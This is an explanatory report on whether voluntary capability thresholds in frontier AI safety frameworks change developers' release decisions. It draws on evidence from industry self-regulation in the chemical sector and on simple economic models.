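# Whether nonbinding capability thresholds change AI developers' release decisions

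## What is a nonbinding capability threshold, and what counts as changing a release decision?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier developers, test those models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A capability threshold is a stated level of such an ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. The standard example is helping a novice make a biological weapon; others concern cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Developers publish their thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a company policy that ties each threshold to safeguards and decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and eleven more companies had followed by the end of 2025.

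Capability thresholds began as nonbinding promises, meaning that no outside body could punish a developer for crossing or rewriting one. Laws now cover some of them, but developers still mostly set the thresholds, run the tests and decide what to release. It is still unclear whether a nonbinding threshold changes those release decisions. It might hold back a developer that would otherwise have pushed ahead, or reassure a cautious one that anything below the threshold is acceptable.

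### From a test result to a decision

Under OpenAI's threshold for biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have done using the tools of 2021. The wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models.

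A description like that becomes a rule only when a developer attaches a response to it. People in the field call the result an if-then commitment: if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place first. (Usage is loose. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, folded the safeguards into their definition of a capability threshold and warned that other people use the term for the ability alone, which is the sense here. They reserved "red line" for an ability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.)

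In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky explains one such commitment in detail. Its "if" condition is met when a model can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

The ideal test of whether a model has crossed a biological weapons threshold would give capable people with no relevant expertise the model, some money and basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that lacked the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes, which range from laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in pathogen to plain question sets. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a set of 322 troubleshooting questions that PhD-level virologists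 wrote. It also describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several frontier models did about four times better on biosecurity tasks than novices with internet search alone.

Test results are hard to interpret. A question set is easier than the real task, so a poor score is decent evidence that the model falls short of the threshold, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model has reached it. A model can also look weaker than it is because the testers prompted it badly, or stronger because it memorised similar questions in training. The primer therefore recommends a buffer, meaning that the developer acts when tests suggest the ability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived. Even then, a developer may be unable to show whether the model is above or below the threshold. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling Canadian legislators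 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

The "then" part of the primer's commitment allows the developer to deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A red team, people whose job is to break the safeguards, tries to extract the advice, and the safeguards pass only if the team fails. If the developer cannot meet these conditions, it must not deploy or keep the model until it can, which probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

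A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold. For example, it could add a filter that holds up under red-team testing and release the model on the date it had already planned.

### Risk thresholds and compute thresholds

A capability threshold is a proxy for how much harm a release would do, which is harder to measure. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of that harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The AI equivalent would be a rule that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points.

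Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, but at present developers can't use them reliably. Unlike aviation, frontier AI doesn't have a long record of failures to count, and it may fail in ways nobody has seen. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

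A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, and a US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, treats compute as at best a first filter and calls capability thresholds an effective compromise between the other two kinds of threshold.

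The compromise leaves each company free to describe the ability in its own way, and the descriptions differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' cyber thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating a whole cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's help would add expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, so anyone asking whether a model "crossed the threshold" has to specify which company's. Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Its earlier policy left the level undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026.

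### Who publishes thresholds

Developers set the thresholds that bear on their releases. A Frontier Model Forum brief explains the kinds of threshold and the trade-offs among them but sets no levels. Researchers have proposed levels, and Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that outsiders could audit, with each company free to be stricter. When Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in 2024, respondents generally favored an arrangement far from current practice, in which neither companies nor governments would set thresholds alone, outsiders could verify them, and governments could enforce them.

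The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main promises: to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The second promise is strong, but the first weakens it considerably because each company chooses its own threshold. Koessler and colleagues report that the text lets companies define the threshold by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment context or something else. An industry alliance in China also organised companies there to sign a separate AI safety commitment, according to World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI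 Safety and Governance* (2026).

METR's December 2025 comparison listed twelve companies with published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds (all but Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's), and nine contained conditions for halting deployment (all but Magic's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's). Eight companies therefore had both a threshold and a halting condition, the two parts of an if-then commitment that could stop a release.

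The other eight signatories had not published what they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, listed six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

The number of companies with a published framework has barely changed since. Zhang, using METR's tracker, still counted twelve on 21 April 2026. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found no published framework at Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu AI), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. But the texts of the frameworks have changed a good deal. Anthropic, Meta and xAI all issued new versions between the end of December 2025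 and April 2026, so METR's breakdown describes some policies that the companies have since replaced.

### Degrees of "nonbinding"

A developer can publish a threshold that nobody, inside or outside the company, is responsible for enforcing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, writing as critics, called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because they found no procedure that connected a breach to a deployment decision.

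Other thresholds are self-enforced. OpenAI's framework commits the company not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and it gives an internal Safety Advisory Group a role in the process. The people responsible for the company's revenue can overrule that group, which is why the Future of Life Institute wants the override removed. A developer can also change its own thresholds. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later.

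Outsiders monitor some capability thresholds but have no power to enforce them. In March 2026, for example, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6. Such a reviewer can catch a mistake or embarrass the company but cannot stop a release.

Some thresholds are now backed by law. California's SB 53 lets a company set its own standards but requires it to follow the framework it wrote (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), while the EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers. Even under SB 53, a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within thirty days, so a threshold that binds one release can be revised before the next.

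### The steps of release, and four ways to change a decision

Release is a series of steps, and a developer can stop at any of them.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Restrict or withdraw it |
| Limited release | Chosen partners or vetted users | Monitor users, cut off access |
| General release with safeguards | The public, through an app or a programming interface (API) | Monitor use, tighten filters, shut the model down |
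| General release without added safeguards | The public, through the same channels | Add filters later, shut the model down |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | Nothing that reaches existing copies |

The last step differs in kind from the others because, as Zhang stresses, people who have the weights can modify the model, remove its safety training and pass it on, and the developer cannot see or reverse this.

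Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected annual harm from each route as *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the expected number of attempts in a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm per success. They then multiply the harm that AI makes possible by an exposure factor for the release condition, which is 1 for a public API, less than 1 for gated access, and can be more than 1 for open weights. Their values are illustrative guesses, as they acknowledge, but the structure is useful because it shows that expected harm depends on how a model is released as well as on its capability score.

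A threshold can change a release in four ways, and treating them as the same leads to bad inferences. It can change *whether* the developer releases a model at all. It can change *when*, if the developer needs another two months to finish its safeguards. It can change *to whom*, if only vetted security firms get a model that would otherwise have gone to everyone. It can also change *with what safeguards*, if the developer adds a filter on questions about pathogens but keeps the same release date and audience. Each change can also make a release more permissive, with an earlier date, wider access or a weaker filter.

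Existing frameworks mostly specify safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that developers' policies and the compute rules set out what a developer must do as capability rises, but include little about who downstream may obtain that capability. If thresholds have effects, they are therefore most likely to appear as added safeguards. Finding such safeguards would not show that a threshold had ever kept a model from the public.

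The categories are hard to tell apart while events are still under way. If a limited release later becomes general, the threshold changed *when* the model was released, but if it stays limited, the threshold changed *to whom* it was released. A company may also use a model internally while withholding it from the public. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers that case by requiring safeguards during development, regardless of deployment plans.

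### The problem of proof

A threshold changed a release decision if the developer would have acted differently without it, but nobody can observe what the developer would have done.

In a simplified example, dangerous capability is scored from 0 to 100, and each developer has a private cut-off above which it would not release a model if no threshold had been published. A published threshold is set at 50, and the only response to crossing it is to hold the model back. A bold developer with a cut-off at 70 would release a model at 40 and hold back a model at 80 regardless of the threshold. The threshold changes its decision only for a model between 50 and 70, and only if the developer keeps its word. A cautious developer with a cut-off at 40 would hold back a model at 45 if there were no published threshold, but may decide to release it because it scores below 50. A threshold of 50 is moderate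 for this pair because it lies between their private cut-offs.

Real cut-offs are vaguer than this and shift with circumstances, but the same problem arises. When a developer withholds a model that crossed its threshold, an outsider sees the same decision whether the model was at 60 or 80. The developer also chooses the threshold, so if it sets it where it meant to stop anyway, it can keep its promise without the promise having changed any decision.

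Comparing companies that publish thresholds with companies that don't is weak evidence of whether thresholds change release decisions, because more cautious companies may be more likely to publish them. There are also too few cases for statistical analysis. METR's comparison included nine companies with capability thresholds, and probably only some of their models have come close to one.

Most of what outsiders know about those cases comes from the developers. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to verify that a model crossed a threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it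 kept its word. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights.

A developer's own explanation of a release decision may be unreliable. A company that delays a model because it is short of computing power, or because its lawyers are nervous, has an incentive to credit its safety framework instead. A company that quietly drops a model may explain nothing, so the case goes unrecorded. Stronger evidence would be a release plan recorded before the test result, which the developer then changed to its own disadvantage, along with an account of the change from someone it did not employ.

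## Why would an unenforced threshold hold a developer back?

A developer that releases a model above its own nonbinding threshold may lose things such as its staff's trust or a government's patience, even though it pays no fine and loses no licence. The people who designed the first frontier safety frameworks were counting on such losses to deter developers, though they didn't expect them to be enough.

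In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's first policy, METR wrote that the risk of an AI catastrophe would fall significantly compared with business as usual if many developers adopted good policies. ("Responsible scaling policy" is an early name for a frontier safety framework, and Anthropic still uses it.) METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and presented the policies as a first step that companies could take while regulators learned from the companies' experience.

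METR hoped that a conditional promise would appeal to people who disagreed about how soon models would become dangerous. People who expect dangerous models soon get a promise to stop when they arrive, and people who think they are decades away give up almost nothing by making it. But this also means a company's willingness to sign is little evidence of whether it will keep its word when doing so would hurt its business.

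### Pressure and planning inside the company

A developer may keep to an unenforced threshold to avoid embarrassment. A critic who thinks a release is reckless only has to show that the company broke its promise, an argument that employees, directors and journalists can all follow. Without a threshold, the critic would have to argue about biology and probabilities, and the company's experts could argue back.

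METR tried to preserve this pressure even for a developer with a reason to break its commitment. It suggested an escape clause for a developer that believes its rivals pose unacceptable risks and has exhausted other ways of preventing those risks. The developer could keep scaling up its models, but it should tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe. Few companies would want to tell them this, even though the clause permits the scaling.

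A published threshold can also help a company that already wants to be careful. Suppose its leaders want a reliable filter on questions about weapons. Researchers have to build the filter, engineers have to run it without slowing down the live product, and the sales team has to deal with biologists whose legitimate questions it blocks. Each group has other priorities and its own opinion of the danger. A public commitment from the leadership settles whether the filter matters, so the teams can focus on how to build it.

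METR argued that just writing a policy makes a developer work out which abilities its current protections couldn't handle and what improvements would be enough, which helps it decide which tests to run first. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky describes the result as a roadmap. A company that expects its models to reach the threshold in N years knows how long it has to secure the weights and make its restrictions resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. He quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, red-teaming and other teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for its next level of safeguards. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic to work on its policy, credits the policy with real effects of this kind, but both he and the company have a stake in the idea.

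Coordination requires leaders who want the safeguards, but not an outside audience. Successful coordination is also hard for outsiders to detect, because a company that prepares in time can release its model on the original date.

### Reputation outside the company

A developer needs the goodwill of its researchers, who can join a rival; its business customers, who can switch to another model; and governments, which can legislate. METR hoped that adopting a policy would become a reliable signal that a developer would notice danger and react to it. A developer that wins trust this way can lose it by breaking its promise.

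Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, described the company's commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The company also said that it wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. After telling the government this, Anthropic would find it awkward to explain a release that ignored the policy.

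Fear of regulation is a weaker incentive than it looks, because a strict law provoked by one developer's breach could also bind the developers that kept their promises. The company that breaks its threshold keeps all the profit from the release but bears only part of the regulatory burden. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes this as a general difficulty with self-regulation, because one firm's failure often harms the whole industry and each firm therefore has an incentive to free-ride on the others' restraint.

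A shared threshold should make it easier to spot a company that releases a model above it. If every developer has promised not to release a model that helps novices make pathogens, a release above that level stands out more than it would if each company relied on private judgement. METR expected outsiders to compare and stress-test the policies, and now collects the published ones in one place to encourage this.

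But a common standard can also make companies harder to tell apart. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study of the chemical industry. Without a shared code, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and observers could learn something about each firm from its response. Signing the same code hides those differences. A shared threshold therefore helps outsiders detect a breach only if they can measure one.

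At present, unenforced thresholds mostly can't hold a developer back. The Future of Life Institute reviewed eight developers' policies as they stood in 2025 and found mainly qualitative thresholds. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly mapped its thresholds to particular test results, and Anthropic shared its detailed list of worrying weapons-related capabilities only with selected organisations. xAI did set a numerical threshold, requiring its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But the questions came from an internal benchmark, and xAI didn't tie a failure to any specific safeguard.

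### How large does the penalty have to be?

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how much reputation a developer would have to lose before it changed its decision. Capability *c* runs from 0 to 100, and releasing a model is worth 10 to its developer. Release also carries an expected harm to the developer, which might come from accidents, lawsuits or its own conscience. This harm rises with capability and equals 0.1*c* for a bold developer and 0.25*c* for a cautious one. Each developer releases a model if the benefit exceeds the expected harm, so the private cut-off is 100 (10 ÷ 0.1) for the bold developer and 40 (10 ÷ 0.25) for the cautious one.

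Now suppose an industry body publishes a threshold at 60, and a developer that releases a model above it suffers a reputational penalty of 8. For such a model, the bold developer's net benefit is 10 − 0.1*c* − 8, which is negative for any *c* above 20. It therefore stops at 60. The cautious developer still stops at 40. (The model leaves out the possibility that the threshold reassures the cautious developer, which is the subject of the next section.)

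If the penalty is only 3, the bold developer's net benefit above the threshold is 10 − 0.1*c* − 3, so it releases models up to 70. It breaks the threshold for models between 60 and 70, but holds back models between 70 and 100 that it would have released without the penalty.

| Reputational penalty | Bold developer stops at | Cautious developer stops at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 3 | 70 | 40 |
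| 4 or more | 60 | 40 |

A penalty of 4 is just enough to make the bold developer comply, and a larger one has no further effect. A stricter threshold needs a larger penalty because the developer gives up more by respecting it. At a threshold of 30, for example, the bold developer would comply only if the penalty were at least 7. Reputation alone is therefore least likely to sustain the thresholds that require bold developers to give up the most.

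The penalty also depends on somebody noticing the breach. If outsiders detect a quarter of breaches, a penalty of 8 becomes an expected penalty of 2, and the bold developer releases models up to 80. Outsiders would have to detect half of breaches for the developer to stop at 60.

Most real thresholds also let the developer release a model if it adds safeguards. Suppose adequate safeguards cost 2 and spare the developer the penalty. The bold developer would then release models between 60 and 80 with safeguards and hold back only those above 80. If the safeguards also reduced its expected cost from accidents, it would also release some models above 80. A threshold can therefore have a large effect on safeguards while stopping few releases.

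Nobody has measured the penalty for an AI developer, but other industries give some idea of whether such a penalty is large enough to matter.

### Evidence from the chemical industry

The best evidence on voluntary commitments concerns pollution, for which there is a kind of record that AI lacks. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so researchers can compare the emissions of firms that joined a voluntary programme with those of firms that didn't.

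The US chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, who reviewed such programmes, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

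Every member of the main trade association had to adopt Responsible Care. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on emissions. Each firm chose its own targets, assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association relied on shaming. It held thousands of meetings a year at which leading firms could identify and press the firms that lagged, and it considered this its most effective form of pressure. It could expel a member but never had, and a board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers that set their own thresholds and test their own models are in a similar position.

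King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much each facility would normally emit given its size and type of production. They counted a facility as dirty for its kind if it emitted more than this estimate.

Dirtier firms were more likely to join, as were larger firms and firms with well-known names, which had more reputation to protect. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members after joining. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis, which relied on firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about calling the programme harmful, but more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster than other firms. Their models explained only a small part of the variation in emissions, and members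 may have looked dirtier partly because they reported more carefully.

King and Lenox also found that the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and that non-members began to improve faster after 1990 while members continued at their old pace. They suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members misses part of the programme's benefit. The same problem arises if firms clean up because they fear new regulation, since a new law would affect both groups.

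Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to improve on the earlier study in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They pointed out that its second analysis depended on the few plants that changed status and used factories' own reports of changes in production, which were unreliable. A plant whose output fell by 20% might record the ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Their main concern was self-selection. A firm might join because it was about to clean up anyway, which would make the programme look effective, or because it was struggling to clean up, which would make it look useless. To get around this, they used the circumstances of each firm's other plants. Pressure from regulators in New Jersey, for example, might persuade Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then be in the programme for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana, so comparing it with a similar plant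 outside the programme would be a fairer test. (This assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another.)

Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, members' plants did no better on average than comparable plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis they did worse, with toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rising by 7–9% relative to the others. Such pollution was falling by about 6% a year across all plants, so joining offset roughly a year of progress. There was no average benefit even after correcting for self-selection, which made the programme look better because the firms that joined were mostly those that found it harder to reduce pollution.

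Responsible Care's record is discouraging for the idea that concern for reputation would hold a developer back. Companies in the industry were frightened, the program had famous members, and peers regularly shamed them, but members still didn't outperform nonmembers.

### A standard with outside auditors

ISO 14001, which the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996, has a better record. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, decide who is responsible for them and have a plan for correcting problems. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash measured how much time each of about 3,700 US facilities spent in violation of the Clean Air Act. They concluded that certified facilities complied better than they would have without joining. The result held when they controlled for past compliance and allowed for compliance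 affecting the decision to join.

Potoski and Prakash compare such a programme to a club. Members pay to join and get a good reputation that outsiders can't share, which persuades them to do things they wouldn't have done alone. Setting up the required system and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. The reputation seems to have mattered more to regulators than to consumers. All nine state and federal regulators they interviewed took the certificate as a sign of some commitment, but only one of three plant managers described it as a signal to consumers. They also note that membership loses its value as a signal if everyone joins. Twelve AI companies have published frameworks, so having one may no longer improve a developer's reputation.

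Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits deter deliberate violations, while the management system catches violations that come from ignorance. The second explanation resembles the coordination mechanism inside an AI company, since some facilities may have been breaking the rules because nobody had the job of following them. They had no direct evidence for either explanation.

Their result is also of limited encouragement for AI thresholds because they measured compliance with laws that regulators could already enforce. A firm that ignored an auditor's warning risked an official penalty. A voluntary standard can evidently help firms obey binding rules, but many AI thresholds have no binding rule behind them.

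### The argument over 33/50

The EPA ran a voluntary programme that asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* traces the programme to a period when companies were becoming nervous about their public image. Firms featured prominently in an advertisement about polluters had immediately gone to the EPA and pledged to do better.

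The EPA's 33/50 programme offered no formal reward for joining. The EPA called participation "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008), meaning that companies would get neither extra scrutiny for staying out nor leniency for taking part. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) found that chemical firms nevertheless had strong incentives to join. They gained public recognition and could hope to avoid future liabilities and the cost of complying with mandatory rules. After correcting for self-selection, the paper also found that participants reduced their toxic releases by more than non-participants did.

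Shanti Gamper-Rabindran reached a less favourable conclusion in a 2006 paper. After excluding two ozone-depleting chemicals that the Clean Air Act required companies to phase out, she found that 33/50 had not reduced emissions in several key industries. Including those chemicals would have credited the voluntary programme with reductions that the law required. Anyone studying AI developers faces the same problem now that some frameworks carry legal duties.

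Studies of 33/50 could use data that companies had to report. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) insisted on such data because other researchers had found that firms' voluntary reports of their greenhouse gas reductions were biased and might be mere greenwash. By contrast, most of the evidence about how AI developers apply their thresholds comes from their voluntary reports.

### What audits, sanctions and self-selection explain

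The three programmes had different goals, and researchers judged them by different measures, so comparing them can't show which feature made ISO 14001 work better. Outside audits are a plausible explanation. In the model above, an audit makes it more likely that somebody notices a breach, and a sanction makes the penalty larger. Responsible Care had no outside verification before 2002 and no penalties for poor performance.

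King and Lenox also drew a contrast with nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, inspects its members' plants. It twice passed its own assessment to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Plant operators therefore knew that a bad report from their peers could lead to government action. It also helped that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them. Frontier AI also has few companies, but regulation does not limit competition between them.

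King and Lenox proposed from this comparison that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in protecting it. AI developers now have some informed outsiders, such as METR, but these outsiders can't impose sanctions. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and judged voluntary commitments by frontier developers to have the weakest institutional design, though these commitments are what govern the most capable systems. Rost acknowledges that this is one analyst's rating.

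Because AI companies choose whether to publish thresholds, comparing those that have with those that haven't could make thresholds look more or less effective than they are. Careful companies may publish them, but so may companies that resemble the dirtier chemical firms, which had more to gain from the protection of a respectable label. If both kinds have published, the average difference between companies with and without thresholds would be close to meaningless.

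### Experiments on recommended and required contributions

Laboratory experiments avoid the self-selection problem because the experimenter decides who faces a rule. In a typical experiment, each member of a small group receives some money and chooses how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each member can earn more by keeping the money and sharing in what the others give.

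In 2001, Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks studied groups that received a shared benefit only if their members' contributions reached a set total. They told some groups how much each member should give, with no penalty for giving less. The recommendation made groups more likely to succeed when members valued the benefit differently, but it made no real difference when they valued it equally. A plausible reason is that members with equal stakes can work out a fair share for themselves, whereas those with unequal stakes need something to coordinate on. AI developers differ a good deal in their resources and their attitude to risk, so a common threshold might help them coordinate in the same way.

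Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova added weak enforcement in a 2008 paper. They set a minimum contribution and checked people at random, but the penalty was too small to make contributing the selfish choice. Groups with a higher minimum contributed more than groups with a lower one, although the financial incentives were the same, so people were evidently responding to the stated rule itself. Contributions still declined over the rounds at much the same rate whatever the minimum, and when the experimenters raised the minimum partway through, contributions rose only temporarily.

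These results support the idea that a stated standard can change behaviour even without a serious penalty. They are weak evidence about companies, because the participants were playing for small sums and had no investors or rival about to launch a competing product. The decline over time is probably the more worrying finding for AI, because a developer faces the same temptation again with every new model.

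### Do public safety ratings move developers?

King and Lenox thought that journalists or campaign groups might act as informed outsiders by publishing data on each firm's performance. The Future of Life Institute tries to do this for AI with its index. A published grade could strengthen reputational pressure because employees, customers and officials would not have to read a dozen frameworks themselves.

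There is little sign so far that ratings have this effect. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework in the Future of Life Institute's comparison of 2025 policies, and they still had none in July 2026. This is weak evidence, since Chinese companies may not care much about an American nonprofit's opinion. But the companies that did have frameworks don't provide clear evidence either. Some revised theirs between the two assessments, but nothing public connects those revisions to their grades, and a critic is unlikely to have asked for Anthropic's decision to drop its cyber category.

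No study appears to isolate the effect of a rating on a release decision. Such a study would be difficult because a company may improve its practices for many reasons in the months after a bad rating, and every large developer is rated at about the same time.

The grades for thresholds also depend largely on what companies write. The Future of Life Institute checks, for instance, whether a threshold is measurable and whether the company links it to particular safeguards. A developer could improve its grade by describing its thresholds more clearly and still release the same models, much as a chemical firm could adopt a hundred management practices without reducing its emissions. A rating would put more pressure on release decisions if the assessor recorded what the developer's own threshold required before each launch, then published whether the developer had done it.

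## Can a threshold lead a cautious developer to release more?

A cautious developer may hold back a model partly because it fears blame if something goes wrong. Without a published threshold, there is no agreed limit on capability, so after an accident critics can say the model was too capable to release, whatever its level. A published threshold lets the developer reply that its model was below the level the industry treats as dangerous. If critics and customers even partly accept this defence, releasing such a model becomes less risky for the developer, and it may release models it would otherwise have held back.

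A published threshold tends to reduce the blame for conduct it permits. This is called the safe-harbour effect, after legal rules that protect anyone who meets a stated standard. A nonbinding threshold doesn't guarantee this protection (though a statute can add it), so the effect depends on people treating the threshold as a standard of acceptable conduct.

The argument can fail for several reasons. A developer that holds a model back because it thinks the model is dangerous, rather than because it fears criticism, has no reason to change its mind. Outsiders may not accept the threshold as an excuse, especially if the developer wrote it. If the threshold is below the developer's private cut-off, the developer was already releasing everything the threshold permits.

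A threshold could also increase pressure to release from inside the company. An employee can cite the policy to object to releasing a model above the threshold, but the head of sales can also cite it to ask why the company is delaying a model that the policy allows. A safety researcher who still thinks that model is too dangerous then has to argue that the policy is wrong.

### Extending the example

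In the earlier example, either developer gains 10 from releasing a model of capability *c*. The bold developer loses 0.1*c* from the release and the cautious one loses 0.25*c*, so their private cut-offs are 100 and 40. Either developer loses a further 8 if it breaks the threshold.

Suppose that fear of blame makes up 0.1*c* of the cautious developer's cost, and that a threshold at 60 removes this part for any model below it. At the remaining cost of 0.15*c*, the developer would be willing to release models up to 66.7 (10 ÷ 0.15). But above 60 the cost returns to 0.25*c*, which is more than 15 even before counting the penalty, so the cautious developer stops at 60, up from 40. The bold developer's limit has fallen from 100.

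The result changes with the level of the threshold:

| Threshold | Bold developer stops at | Cautious developer stops at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 | 66.7 |

A threshold at 30 makes both developers stricter because it is below both private cut-offs. A threshold at 80 lowers the bold developer's cut-off by only 20 points and raises the cautious developer's by almost 27, to 66.7. The cautious developer goes no higher because its remaining worries about the model outweigh the benefit of release beyond that point.

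Comparing the two movements in points is misleading, because a release at 90 probably does more harm than a release at 50. If each developer's models are spread evenly over the scale, and the public harm from a release is proportional to the model's capability, then the total harm from one developer is proportional to the square of its cut-off. Without a threshold, the bold developer would contribute 10,000 units of harm (100²) and the cautious one 1,600 (40²). The table shows the total for different mixtures of developers.

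| Threshold | One bold, one cautious | One bold, two cautious | One bold, four cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,600 | 13,200 | 16,400 |
| 30 | 1,800 | 2,700 | 4,500 |
| 60 | 7,200 | 10,800 | 18,000 |
| 80 | 10,844 | 15,289 | 24,178 |

With one developer of each kind, every threshold reduces total harm, although the one at 80 reduces it by less than 7%. With two cautious developers for each bold one, the threshold at 80 increases total harm. With four, the threshold at 60 does too. These results also depend on how quickly harm rises with capability. If it rose with the square of capability, a threshold at 60 would reduce total harm even with four cautious developers for each bold one, because stopping the bold developer's most capable models would matter much more.

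The most worrying case is a threshold that people accept as an excuse but don't enforce. If there is no penalty for a breach, the bold developer still goes to 100, while the cautious developer moves from 40 to 60 because the threshold relieves it of blame. The public would then be better off without the threshold. This case is plausible because outsiders can rarely tell whether a model has crossed one of today's mostly qualitative thresholds.

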